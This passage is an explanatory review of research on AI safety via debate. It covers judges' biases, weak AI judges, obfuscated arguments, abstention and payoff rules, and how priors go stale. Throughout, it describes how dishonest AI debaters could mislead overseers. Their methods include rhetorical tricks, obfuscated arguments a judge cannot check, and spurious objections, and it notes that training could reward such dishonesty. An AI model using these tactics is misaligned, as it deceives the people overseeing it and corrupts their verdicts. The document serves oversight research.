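One of Bowman's doubts was whether human judges have blind spots that training can't remove. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested several ways a debater might exploit such blind spots in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). AI debaters argued over who was guilty in four short detective stories. In each debate, one accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the story had thought that suspect guilty. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and never saw the story.

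For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered debate, one side used a rhetorical strategy in its arguments and rebuttals, while the other side's text stayed the same. The side using the strategy defended the correct answer in half of these debates and the wrong answer in the other half.

| Strategy | What the debater did | Shift in verdicts towards that debater |
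|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Used more words and supporting detail than the argument needed | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Built later arguments around the facts it had presented at the start | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points |

Taken together, the strategies shifted verdicts by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each strategy, and none of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. The data also provide no evidence that one works better than another.

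The strategies seem to have helped the second speaker, but there is no sign that they helped the first. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time in the ordinary debates, 67% when the first speaker used a strategy, and 50% when the second speaker did. The average of 8.6 points is half the difference between the last two figures, so it doesn't show this difference between the speakers. With only 72 judges in the ordinary debates, the difference could be due to chance.

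The effect may be smaller or larger in other debates. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the strategy and moved none away, so a random sample of such rhetoric might have had less effect. But they also chose the strategies in advance and told the models to use them, whereas a debater trained to win could look for whatever works best on its judge.

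Judges were right only about 51% of the time in both the ordinary and the altered debates. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference that appears larger than the effect of any rhetorical strategy. Some of this difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because the truthful debater always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, and one pair may have been harder.

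Judges' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. About 29% of judges rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of those judges had identified the culprit. The odds of siding with the debater who used the strategy rose by about 19% with each extra point of confidence, although the evidence for this trend is weak (p = 0.048).

Noticing the rhetoric did not make judges more accurate either. The 30% who could tell which side was using a strategy named the right culprit 52% of the time, and the other judges did so 51% of the time. Those who could tell chose the side using the strategy 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. One would expect this if judges simply distrusted whoever used the rhetoric, since that debater was telling the truth half the time.

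The reasons judges gave were a better guide to whether they were right than their confidence was. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of the judges who relied on physical evidence had judged the two easier stories, which explains part of the difference. Still, in a story about a stolen necklace, 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest.

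Other studies have found confidence more useful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied how debate changes people's prior beliefs about little-known technologies. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' calibration, measured by Brier score, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which a single adviser tried to persuade them.

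The results allow a rough comparison of how often judges in debates were both confident and wrong:

| Study | What counts as confident | Confident verdicts that were right | Confident errors as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 95% or more | 88% | 6% or 7%, by Bowman's account |
| Khan and colleagues | 75% or more | 94% | about 4% |
| Carro and colleagues | 85 or more out of 100 | 75% | about 7% |
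| Liu and colleagues | 6 or 7 out of 7 | under 50% | over 14% |

The scales differ, and Bowman did not say what level of confidence he had in mind. Even so, high confidence was a fairly good sign that judges were right when they could see verified quotations relevant to the question. It did not indicate a correct verdict in the detective stories, where both sides kept to the facts but disagreed about what they meant. Obfuscated arguments may be closer to the detective stories in this respect, since nearly every step a judge checks is correct.

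### Weak AI judges

Many proposals for debate use AI judges, because people can't read enough debates to train a large model. The most detailed recent evidence on these judges comes from two accounts of one research project. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge*, rewritten in June 2026, also covers mathematics. They recorded only whether a judge accepted or rejected each answer, so their results show whether it accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones, but not how confident it was.

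In debate, a strong model proposed an answer and a second copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. Debate gave better verdicts than consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject.

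Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by a two-part threshold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the code and logic experiments where debate helped, judges did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B, which debate did not help on code, checked in 67% to 82% of such cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, apparently because having a critic led it to check less.

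This explanation is plausible, but it is based on five pairs of models, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs. The experiments therefore can't show whether either condition matters without the other, or whether both reflect how capable the models are.

Where debate helped on code and logic, it reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers hardly changed. These verdicts are meant to serve as training rewards, so accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, which is a worse error than withholding a reward the model had earned.

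This is why the researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which counts both kinds of error, instead of by accuracy. A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 also favours judges who split their verdicts evenly, even at random. If debate only made judges less inclined to agree, their scores could rise without their judgment improving.

Elasky and colleagues used Youden's J, which adds the share of right answers accepted to the share of wrong answers rejected and subtracts one. A judge that guesses at random scores zero on average, however often it says yes. Debate kept its advantage on this measure in all five successful combinations, and plain accuracy in them rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points, so the improvement seems to be real.

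The same judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. With the stronger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, it fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view, despite instructions to check it. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they come only from correct verdicts.

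Most of the critics' errors were failures to object when the proposer defended a wrong answer. With no flaw pointed out, the judge tended to accept the answer. An obfuscated argument would produce a similar transcript, except that the honest debater would know something was wrong and could at least say so.

Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol. It had little chance to arise in their debates. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed very few verdicts. The critic usually needed only one concrete objection, such as an input on which the program fails. These results do not show how the same judges would handle an argument to which the critic had no such objection.

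### Judges who cannot follow the subject

A judge who can't see the story lacks information but can still understand every quotation. Supervising a much more capable AI system may be closer to judging an argument in a field one has never studied. *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions tests at Google DeepMind in which debate brought no benefit when weaker AI models judged science and general knowledge questions without a hidden text.

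Researchers at New York University tried to create a wide gap in expertise between human judges and AI models. They hired five people with no programming experience and showed them a short function, an input and two possible outputs. One function, for example, counted the even and odd palindromes below 12, and the judge had to decide whether it returned (4, 6) or (10, 2). AI models argued for the outputs, either in a debate or as a single consultant, and the judges could use a search engine. The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

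The gap was much narrower in practice than in theory. Some judges worked through the code themselves. In the first pilot, one debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. In the second, which used harder problems and the model Claude 3 Opus, a consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. Judges did so well with a single consultant that the researchers concluded the dishonest models weren't persuasive enough for a valid test. On the harder problems, models defending the correct answer also made too many mistakes.

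The researchers dropped the project in that form and did not regard it as evidence against debate. It is hardly evidence for debate either, because judges who catch clumsy lies may still miss skilful ones, and there were too few debates to measure calibration. One judge's explanation suggests a possible weakness. This judge accepted a consultant's answer, without much confidence, because the consultant gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. A capable dishonest debater could easily be that consistent. Models have improved a lot since these pilots, so repeating them now might provide the test the researchers wanted.

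### Errors that the honest debater cannot find

In nearly all of these experiments, the honest debater could win by quoting the decisive passage from a story, pointing to a clue or producing an input that broke a program. When it lost, it had often overlooked the evidence, or the judge had ignored it. The results are good evidence that judges can be confidently wrong after ordinary persuasion, and that debate usually misleads them less than a single adviser does. But we can't infer from them how confident judges become when the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't locate the error.

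No published experiment seems to have planted an error of that kind and measured the judge's confidence. The physics debates come closest, but there is no count of how often obfuscation succeeded in them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in prover-estimator debate, which is meant to resist obfuscation. The models exploited weaknesses in the protocol's other participant or produced uninformative debates. But Guan and Hou did not plant errors, and models with only a billion parameters may fail at long arguments for many other reasons.

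A different experiment shows how correct checks can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI models debated questions about three invented worlds. The judge knew nothing about them but could ask another model to check a few factual claims. Without checks, the larger of two AI judges was wrong in 1.9% of 318 debates. With two checks it was wrong in 9.4%, and with five in 5.3%. The smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% without checks to 26.1% with two.

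About 60% of the larger judge's new errors arose because the checking model was too strict or mistaken and rejected a true statement by the honest debater, which was largely a fault in the set-up. But about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors arose because it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more. A judge who checks a few sound steps of an obfuscated argument could make a similar mistake, although those steps would be relevant and the error would be elsewhere in the argument.

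A direct test looks feasible if researchers write the false argument themselves, so that they know where the error is and the debaters do not. The factoring example from Barnes and Christiano would allow this, because whoever multiplied the two primes would know which of the dishonest debater's claims was false. Judges would also need to see sound arguments of the same length and style, and to give a probability for each conclusion. Obfuscation would have left judges uninformed if they stayed near 50% on both sound and false arguments, and misled them if they became equally confident in both.

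## Letting the judge return no verdict

A judge who has learned nothing from a debate does harm only if required to give a verdict. Anthropic hoped that letting judges leave debates undecided would limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. This option comes from a research agenda that Bowman and Tamera Lanham wrote for Anthropic and New York University, and that Anthropic's 2023 debate update quotes. Under their rule, which they called "graceful failures," the judge doesn't have to decide if neither side makes a complete and convincing case.

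The rule is workable because the judge in Bowman and Lanham's agenda reads one continuous dialogue and assesses the entire argument. A judge in the 2018 protocol sees only one line of argument, so can't say whether the whole case was complete. Bowman and Lanham expected their approach to make debates less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take enormous effort to settle and others would perhaps be impossible.

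In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman prioritized precision (the share of verdicts that are right) over recall (the share of all questions that get a right verdict). In his example, a model is asked to propose drug molecules for a new disease, and a tentative answer that nobody has reason to trust would be of little help. He would accept many unresolved debates if the resolved ones were reliable, so he wanted judges to be able to stay at 50% even when one side had argued better.

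Bowman described his protocol as having two somewhat redundant safeguards. The judge needs a fully satisfactory argument before deciding, and an opposing debater criticises anything the judge might rely on. He wanted both so that the protocol wouldn't depend on infallible human reasoning. An obfuscated argument removes much of this redundancy because the opponent can't say where the error is. The result then depends mainly on whether the judge notices that the case is incomplete.

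### Error against coverage

A judge who withholds some verdicts accepts lower coverage, the share of questions that get a verdict, in the hope of a lower error rate. Suppose there are 1,000 debates, each between a true and a false answer. In 600 of them the arguments are clear, and the judge picks the right answer 97% of the time. In the other 400 a debater has obfuscated the arguments, and the judge can do no better than chance. A judge who must always decide makes 18 errors in the clear debates and about 200 in the obfuscated ones, an error rate of about 22%. A judge who recognises the 400 obfuscated debates and withholds a verdict on them makes 18 errors in 600 verdicts, which lowers the error rate to 3% and coverage to 60%.

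Now suppose that 40 of the obfuscated debates look clear to the judge, who decides all 40 for the false side. The judge then makes 58 errors in 640 verdicts, which is triple the earlier error rate, even though the judge missed only a tenth of the obfuscated debates.

| Obfuscated debates that the judge takes for clear ones | Verdicts | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 18 | 3.0% |
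| 40 | 640 | 58 | 9.1% |
| 145 | 745 | 163 | 21.9% |
| 200 | 800 | 218 | 27.3% |
| (Forced verdicts on all 1,000) | 1,000 | 218 | 21.8% |

The rule depends on the judge's ability to recognise an unclear debate. If the judge fails to recognise 145 of the 400 obfuscated debates, the verdicts are no more reliable than forced ones, and there are fewer of them. This can happen because a judge who guesses at random on obfuscated debates is right half the time, whereas a judge who withholds only when in doubt still decides the ones in which the false side was most convincing.

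A stricter judge can also lose right verdicts, because long honest arguments look much like obfuscated ones. Suppose a stricter judge catches all 40 obfuscated debates that the other judge missed, but also withholds a verdict on 150 of the clear debates. This leaves 450 verdicts, about 14 of them wrong. Compared with the other judge, the stricter one avoids about 45 wrong verdicts and gives up about 145 right ones. The stricter judge is better only if a wrong verdict does more than about three times as much harm as a right verdict does good.

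Machine-learning researchers study this trade as selective prediction. As *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains, the system answers "I don't know" when a selection rule finds its prediction too uncertain. Researchers can choose the rule to keep the share of wrong answers, among those the system gives, below a set level. The standard version assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Debaters who learn which arguments get past the judge would break that assumption. Researchers can instead keep adjusting the rule as feedback comes in, but people who need debate because they can't check the answers will have little feedback.

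Withholding verdicts worked fairly well in Khan and colleagues' debates, where dropping the less confident judgments raised accuracy. It would help less with judges who are overconfident when they feel sure, as Michael and colleagues' judges were.

AI judges can also become more decisive without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), AI judges compared each pair of arguments in both orders. A judge abstained if it called a tie or if its preference changed with the order. A model with 4 billion parameters abstained on 33.5% of pairs, and one with 31 billion on 10.7%. When the smaller model decided, it agreed with human ratings of argument quality 78.5% of the time, and the larger one agreed about as often. Reversing the order takes only one extra comparison per pair and helps find doubtful verdicts, but it wouldn't expose an obfuscated argument that looks sound in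 either position.

### What a draw is worth to a debater

Suppose a debater scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the judge withholds a verdict. If the judge is right in 97% of clear debates, a debater assigned the false answer has an expected score of −0.94 in those debates. The debater can raise this to 0 by making the debate so unclear that the judge withholds a verdict.

A draw gives the obfuscating debater 0, the same as its average payoff from a coin toss, so allowing draws does nothing to discourage obfuscation. It does prevent false acceptances when the judge recognises the obfuscation. A judge that has to choose accepts the false answer in half of the obfuscated debates. If it can withhold a verdict instead, those debates end with no answer, which makes debate less useful.

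The same holds when rewards depend on the judge's confidence, as they do in Bowman's protocol. A debater who leaves the judge at 50% gets nothing, which is still better than losing.

A debater who can choose its own answer could give the true one. If both debaters do so, presumably neither wins and both score 0. A debater who defends a false answer with an obfuscated argument averages more than 0 if it fools the judge more often than it gets caught. In the 1,024-step example, the judge's checks would catch the dishonest debater only about 2% of the time. If 10% of such arguments looked conclusive to the judge and the rest ended in draws, the dishonest debater would average +0.08 and its honest opponent −0.08. Training would then favour dishonesty even though most of these debates ended undecided.

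### Making the proposer bear the burden of proof

When one system proposes an answer and another criticises it, the scoring can count an unclear debate as a loss for the proposer. A proposer with a false claim then scores −1 whether the critic refutes the claim or the judge is left confused. Obfuscation helps the proposer only if the judge mistakes the argument for a clear case.

But counting unclear debates against the proposer gives the critic a motive to confuse the judge. A critic facing a true proposal scores −1 if the debate is clear. If it makes the debate unclear, it scores +1 under this rule, a gain of two points, whereas it would score 0 and gain only one point if unclear debates were draws. AI critics have already learned in training to win with spurious objections. A dishonest critic may only have to claim that a long, true argument contains an error somewhere. If half of the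 400 obfuscated debates concerned true proposals, the rule would count 200 true proposals as defeated.

Supervisors can limit this damage by scoring an unclear debate as a loss for the proposer while recording that the question is still open. Nobody then mistakes the loss for evidence that the claim is false, and the proposer still has no reason to obfuscate, although the critic does.

Vojtech Kovarik argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that penalising both debaters when a debate ends unclear would discourage honest criticism. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater starts with even odds and, after pointing out the flaw, wins 55% of the debates that don't end in confusion. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and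 a draw 0, its expected score is 0 if it keeps quiet. Pointing out the flaw raises that to +0.09 if confusion counts as a draw, but lowers it to −0.01 if confusion counts as a loss for both sides, so under that rule the debater does better to keep quiet.

| If the debate stays unclear | Proposer | Critic | Main effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0 | 0 | Whichever side is losing gains by confusing the judge |
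| Both lose | −1 | −1 | A critic may keep quiet about a real but complicated flaw |
| Proposer loses | −1 | +1 | A critic gains by confusing the judge about a true proposal |

Work on a different problem gives some formal support for the burden of proof. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a decision-maker who announces in advance when it will accept, reject or abstain. Each applicant then decides whether to spend resources to look better than it is. Applicants gain only from acceptance, so abstention is as bad for them as rejection, just as an unclear debate is as bad for a proposer as a lost one. The paper proves that the option to abstain, used optimally, never leaves the decision-maker worse off, because the decision-maker could always choose never to abstain.

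Their worked example is more informative because it shows how abstention can deter cheating. Applicants' true quality is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and only those above zero deserve acceptance. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and faking subtracts the square of the distance faked, so nobody will fake more than one unit. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes their way up to zero, and the decision-maker wrongly accepts them, a quarter of all applicants. If the decision-maker instead abstains on anyone who appears to be between −1 and 1, applicants between −1 and 0 stop faking because they would have to fake more than one unit to get in. The decision-maker abstains on them and makes no errors. Deserving applicants between 0 and 1 still get in, but they now have to put effort into looking better than they are, much as honest debaters would have to work harder to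 make a true claim look clear.

Abstention has no benefit in the example if even the worst applicant can easily look like the best. Obfuscated arguments may be closer to this case, because Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. The rule would then pose little risk to a proposer who bears the burden of proof, as long as its arguments looked complete.

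Competitive debate between people gives the side with the burden of proof an advantage to compensate. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes American policy debate, in which the affirmative side has to prove its proposition but speaks last. Neither side may introduce new arguments in the last four speeches, so the negative side can't save its best objection until it is too late to answer. An AI protocol could copy this rule to stop critics from holding back objections, but a critic could still claim from the start that a long argument contains an error somewhere.

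Two former competitive debaters replied that human formats teach more about how debate fails than about its potential. One suggested using the recursion payments that Barnes and Christiano had described, in which a debater gives up a little of its score to continue the debate. A proposer could use these to answer a misleading objection made in the critic's last speech. This would help against an objection that is wrong in some specific way, but if a true argument takes hundreds of steps to defend, the proposer might have to give up more score than it could win.

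Prover-estimator debate has something like a built-in burden of proof. According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, a prover who lies can expect a reward near zero, while an honest prover with a suitable argument can get a positive one.

### Rewarding debaters who concede

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, by Abram Demski, proposes payoffs that would give debaters a reason to concede. The judge scores each reply as it comes, not the whole debate at the end. A debater who makes an apparently decisive objection gets +1, and the opponent whose argument it defeats loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

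In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then points out that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes. Both finish on −1, whereas both would have finished on 0 if the second AI had conceded at once.

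The penalty has to be larger than the reward because a debate may end before anyone can answer a lie. Suppose it ends at that point with probability *p*, and that the opponent otherwise always refutes the lie. If the penalty were 1, a liar would gain 1 point and lose it again only if the debate continued, for an average gain of *p*, so lying would always be worth trying. With a penalty of 2, the average is 2*p* − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

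These payoffs discourage false objections that an opponent can refute, which addresses part of the problem that the burden of proof makes worse, but they don't deal with obfuscated arguments. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that debaters can learn to find these. A debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that it is wrong but can't explain why, so it can only concede or say something unconvincing. If the argument supports a false proposal, the proposal stands and neither debater loses anything. If a critic uses an obfuscated objection against a true proposal and the judge finds it decisive, the critic gains 1 and the honest proposer loses 2.

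Honest critics may also stay silent when they have a good objection. A critic gains 1 point for objecting but loses 2 if the proposer rebuts the objection, even with a false reply. A critic who thinks a successful reply is more than 50% likely does better by conceding. The judge can't tell this concession from one made because the proposal was good.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, challenged Demski on this in the comments. Shah argued that a dishonest first player could make a false claim and the second would concede, which he thought was worse than the outcome under zero-sum scoring. Demski eventually acknowledged that the claimed benefit required "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall".

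Shah suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", with the reward split or given to nobody. He thought even a one-step debate could then settle any question whose answer comes with a proof the judge can check. Demski replied that a single step would produce maximally convincing arguments with little relation to the truth. They disagree about whether judges can tell when they haven't seen a real proof. That ability also determines how many of the 400 obfuscated debates judges fail to catch.

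Shah also argued that in the worst case no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. If every argument, true or false, has some reply that convinces the judge, then every honest strategy has an equivalent one that is sometimes dishonest. Demski agreed that this holds for sufficiently capable debaters, but hoped that training would find honest replies first because they are easier to find. Obfuscation is a problem for that hope because neither debater can find the honest replies to obfuscated arguments.

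### Questions that stay unanswered

No scoring rule will produce a sound verdict if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for the judge. Bowman conceded that in this case his own protocol leaves us "stuck". His example was an answer that one can prove only by checking exponentially many cases. The 2018 proposal was meant to reach such answers, but Bowman thought theoretical problems still prevented this. If such questions turned out to be central to safety, he said, researchers would have to return to that approach.

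Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments short or robust enough to check. If they are right, a judge who withholds a verdict whenever an argument might be obfuscated will often withhold one on the most important questions. The overall share of questions that get a verdict can hide this. A developer might get verdicts on 60% of all questions, including nearly every routine question about code but hardly any about whether a complicated plan is dangerous.

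Kovarik suggested a different precaution, allowing debate only on classes of questions where there are strong reasons to think it safe. He was fairly confident that people could judge mathematical proofs, but wouldn't trust himself to judge how to decide the future of the universe. He placed how to cure cancer somewhere in between. If supervisors choose the questions in advance, a debater can't get a verdict on an excluded question by making its argument look clear. But they also lose the answers to excluded questions that debate would have settled, and a debater may still find obfuscated arguments within the permitted classes.

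## Prior beliefs and default actions when a debate settles nothing

When a judge withholds a verdict, someone still has to decide what to do, and the outcome depends on the judge's prior and on the default action. The prior is the probability the judge started with, which an uninformative debate leaves unchanged. The default is whatever people do without a verdict, such as leaving a piece of software as it is.

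The right default can be to reject a proposal even when the judge's prior favors it. Suppose an AI system proposes a change to the software in a hospital's infusion pumps, the debate settles nothing, and the judge's prior is 95% that the change is sound. A sound change would do 1 unit of good and a faulty one 50 units of harm. Accepting the change brings an expected 0.95 units of good and 2.5 units of harm, so the hospital should reject it even though it is probably sound. In general, accepting a proposal is worthwhile only if the probability that it is good exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm a bad proposal does and B is the benefit of a good one. For the pumps, that threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

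If developers later treat the hospital's refusal as a finding that the change was faulty, and train the system on that finding, they will penalise sound work in 95% of such cases.

### How the prior sets the error rate

Suppose the debates over 1,000 proposals have settled nothing. The judge can't tell the good proposals from the bad, so the sensible choice is to accept them all or reject them all. In this example, accepting a good proposal brings a benefit of 1, accepting a bad one does a harm of 10, and rejecting either changes nothing.

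| Share of proposals that are bad | Mistakes if the judge rejects all | Mistakes if the judge accepts all | Net benefit of accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50 | +450 |
| 30% | 700 | 300 | −2,300 |
| 60% | 400 | 600 | −5,600 |

With these stakes, a judge should accept unresolved proposals only if fewer than 1 in 11 are bad. If 30% are bad, rejecting everything produces more than twice as many mistakes as accepting everything, but is still much better because rejecting a good proposal does far less harm than accepting a bad one.

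The judge also needs the right prior for unresolved proposals. Suppose 5% of all proposals are bad, and debates end unclear for 80% of bad proposals and 20% of good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 40 bad ones and 190 good ones end in unclear debates, so 17% of the unresolved proposals are bad. A judge who accepts all 230, assuming that only 5% of them are bad, does 210 units of net harm.

### How a prior goes stale

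Even a correct prior can become wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose 5% of unresolved proposals were bad when the judge's prior was set, and training then rewards the system for whatever the judge accepts. If the share of bad proposals rises to 30%, a judge who still relies on the old figure will keep accepting every unresolved proposal with 95% confidence, though only 70% are good. If each good proposal gains 1 and each bad one loses 10, the result per 1,000 proposals will fall from a gain of 450 to a loss of 2,300.

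Selecting among drafts can make an old prior too optimistic even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose a developer has the system draft seven plans and submits the most convincing one. If 5% of drafts are bad, independently of one another, and a bad draft always looks the most convincing, then about 30% of submitted plans will be bad (1 − 0.95⁷). That last assumption is extreme, but selecting from more drafts raises the share of bad plans whenever bad plans look better than good ones.

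There is some evidence that supervision gets harder as systems improve. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models produce answers that are harder to criticise, although they also become better critics. In another study they cite, debate was the most successful oversight method tested at a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A failure rate measured on one model is therefore a poor prior for a stronger one.

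Judges' trust can also increase when it shouldn't. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Consultants of every strength argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges had no reason to agree more with the stronger ones.

If debates look the same as before, supervisors can't tell from them that the prior is out of date. They need outside evidence, such as an audit of proposals already accepted. In a random sample of 20, they would find four or more bad proposals about 89% of the time if 30% were bad, but only about 2% of the time if 5% were. This works only if the auditors can tell which proposals are bad, which may be hardest for those whose debates were unclear.

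### Sceptical priors for long arguments

A judge could try to guard against obfuscation by distrusting long arguments. If the judge assumes that each step independently has a 99% chance of being true, an argument of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being sound, and one of 1,024 steps has about a 0.003% chance. Neither a sound argument nor an obfuscated one of that length will persuade this judge, and the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up were also long.

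The number of true claims this policy rejects depends on who makes the long arguments. If half of 200 long arguments support false claims, rejecting them all avoids 100 false acceptances and loses 100 true claims. If only 20 support false claims, the judge loses 180 true claims to avoid 20 false ones. If accepting a false claim does ten times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, rejecting all 200 is still slightly better than accepting them all, so a sceptical prior can be the right policy even though it doesn't help the judge tell which long arguments support true claims.

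Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give a badly wrong answer, because the errors may not be independent. In the formal recipe for an obfuscated argument, a false claim produces exactly one false step and a true claim produces none. If the claim is 50% likely to be true, the argument is 50% likely to be sound, whether it has 4 steps or 1,024. A judge who assumes that each step is 99% likely to be true and multiplies gets 0.003% for 1,024 steps, but that figure comes from the assumption and gives no information about the claim.

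A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the judge gives an argument a 37% chance of being sound and would give the claim a 40% chance of being true if the argument were unsound. The claim's probability is then 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.40, or about 62%. A judge who reported 37% would be leaving out the chance that the claim is true even though the argument is unsound.

A rule based on counting steps is also easy to game. A dishonest debater can present 1,024 steps as ten sweeping claims. If each claim is given a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 90%. An honest debater who breaks the reasoning into pieces small enough to check would be given a much lower probability.

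### People who start with strong beliefs

These calculations assume that judges know their priors and change them only when the evidence warrants it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 68 people with strong beliefs about COVID-19, of whom 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. They judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. For each claim, they gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

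| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both improved by about 7 points in debate. The gap between debate and consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. The two groups started with similar accuracy, so a judge's general outlook poorly predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim.

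The researchers also grouped judges by how confident they were in their first answer:

| Confidence before | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Wrong answers that debate corrected | Wrong answers that consultancy corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 76.7% | 56.4% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 66.7% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 70.7% | 63.4% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

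Debate helped most when judges had little confidence in their first answer, though that group included only about 60 debates and 55 consultancies, judging from the published figures. Two thirds of judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer were still wrong after the debate. No difference between debate and consultancy in correcting wrong answers was statistically significant.

Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping correct beliefs more often. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct initial answer, the judge abandoned it about 60% of the time.

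Mainstream judges were wrong both before and after the session in about a fifth of debates and about a fifth of consultancies. In these sessions, their confidence rose by 9.9% in debates and by 20.0% in consultancies. An uninformative debate should have left their confidence unchanged, so these judges had become somewhat more misled.

The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage, since some of the difference may come from better and more practised judges. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges of climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

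Carro and colleagues studied weaker beliefs, about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They first asked participants a general question, such as whether a supersonic aircraft had ever been built, and used the answers to separate those with true general beliefs from those with false ones. Each participant then judged a single debate or consultancy on a more specific point, argued by Claude Opus 4.5.

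Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected 21% of judges and misled 4%. The improvement is real, but the final accuracy, 53 out of 92 judges, is too close to half to rule out guessing. Judges' earlier beliefs still mattered after the debate. Those with a true general belief ended at 70.2% accuracy, and those with a false one rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second group's average confidence rose from 61 to 70, although most of them were still wrong.

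As in the experiments with stories, the honest debaters in both studies could usually offer facts directly relevant to the claim. Judges in an obfuscated debate would presumably lack such facts and rely even more on their prior beliefs.

### Changing an AI judge's prior

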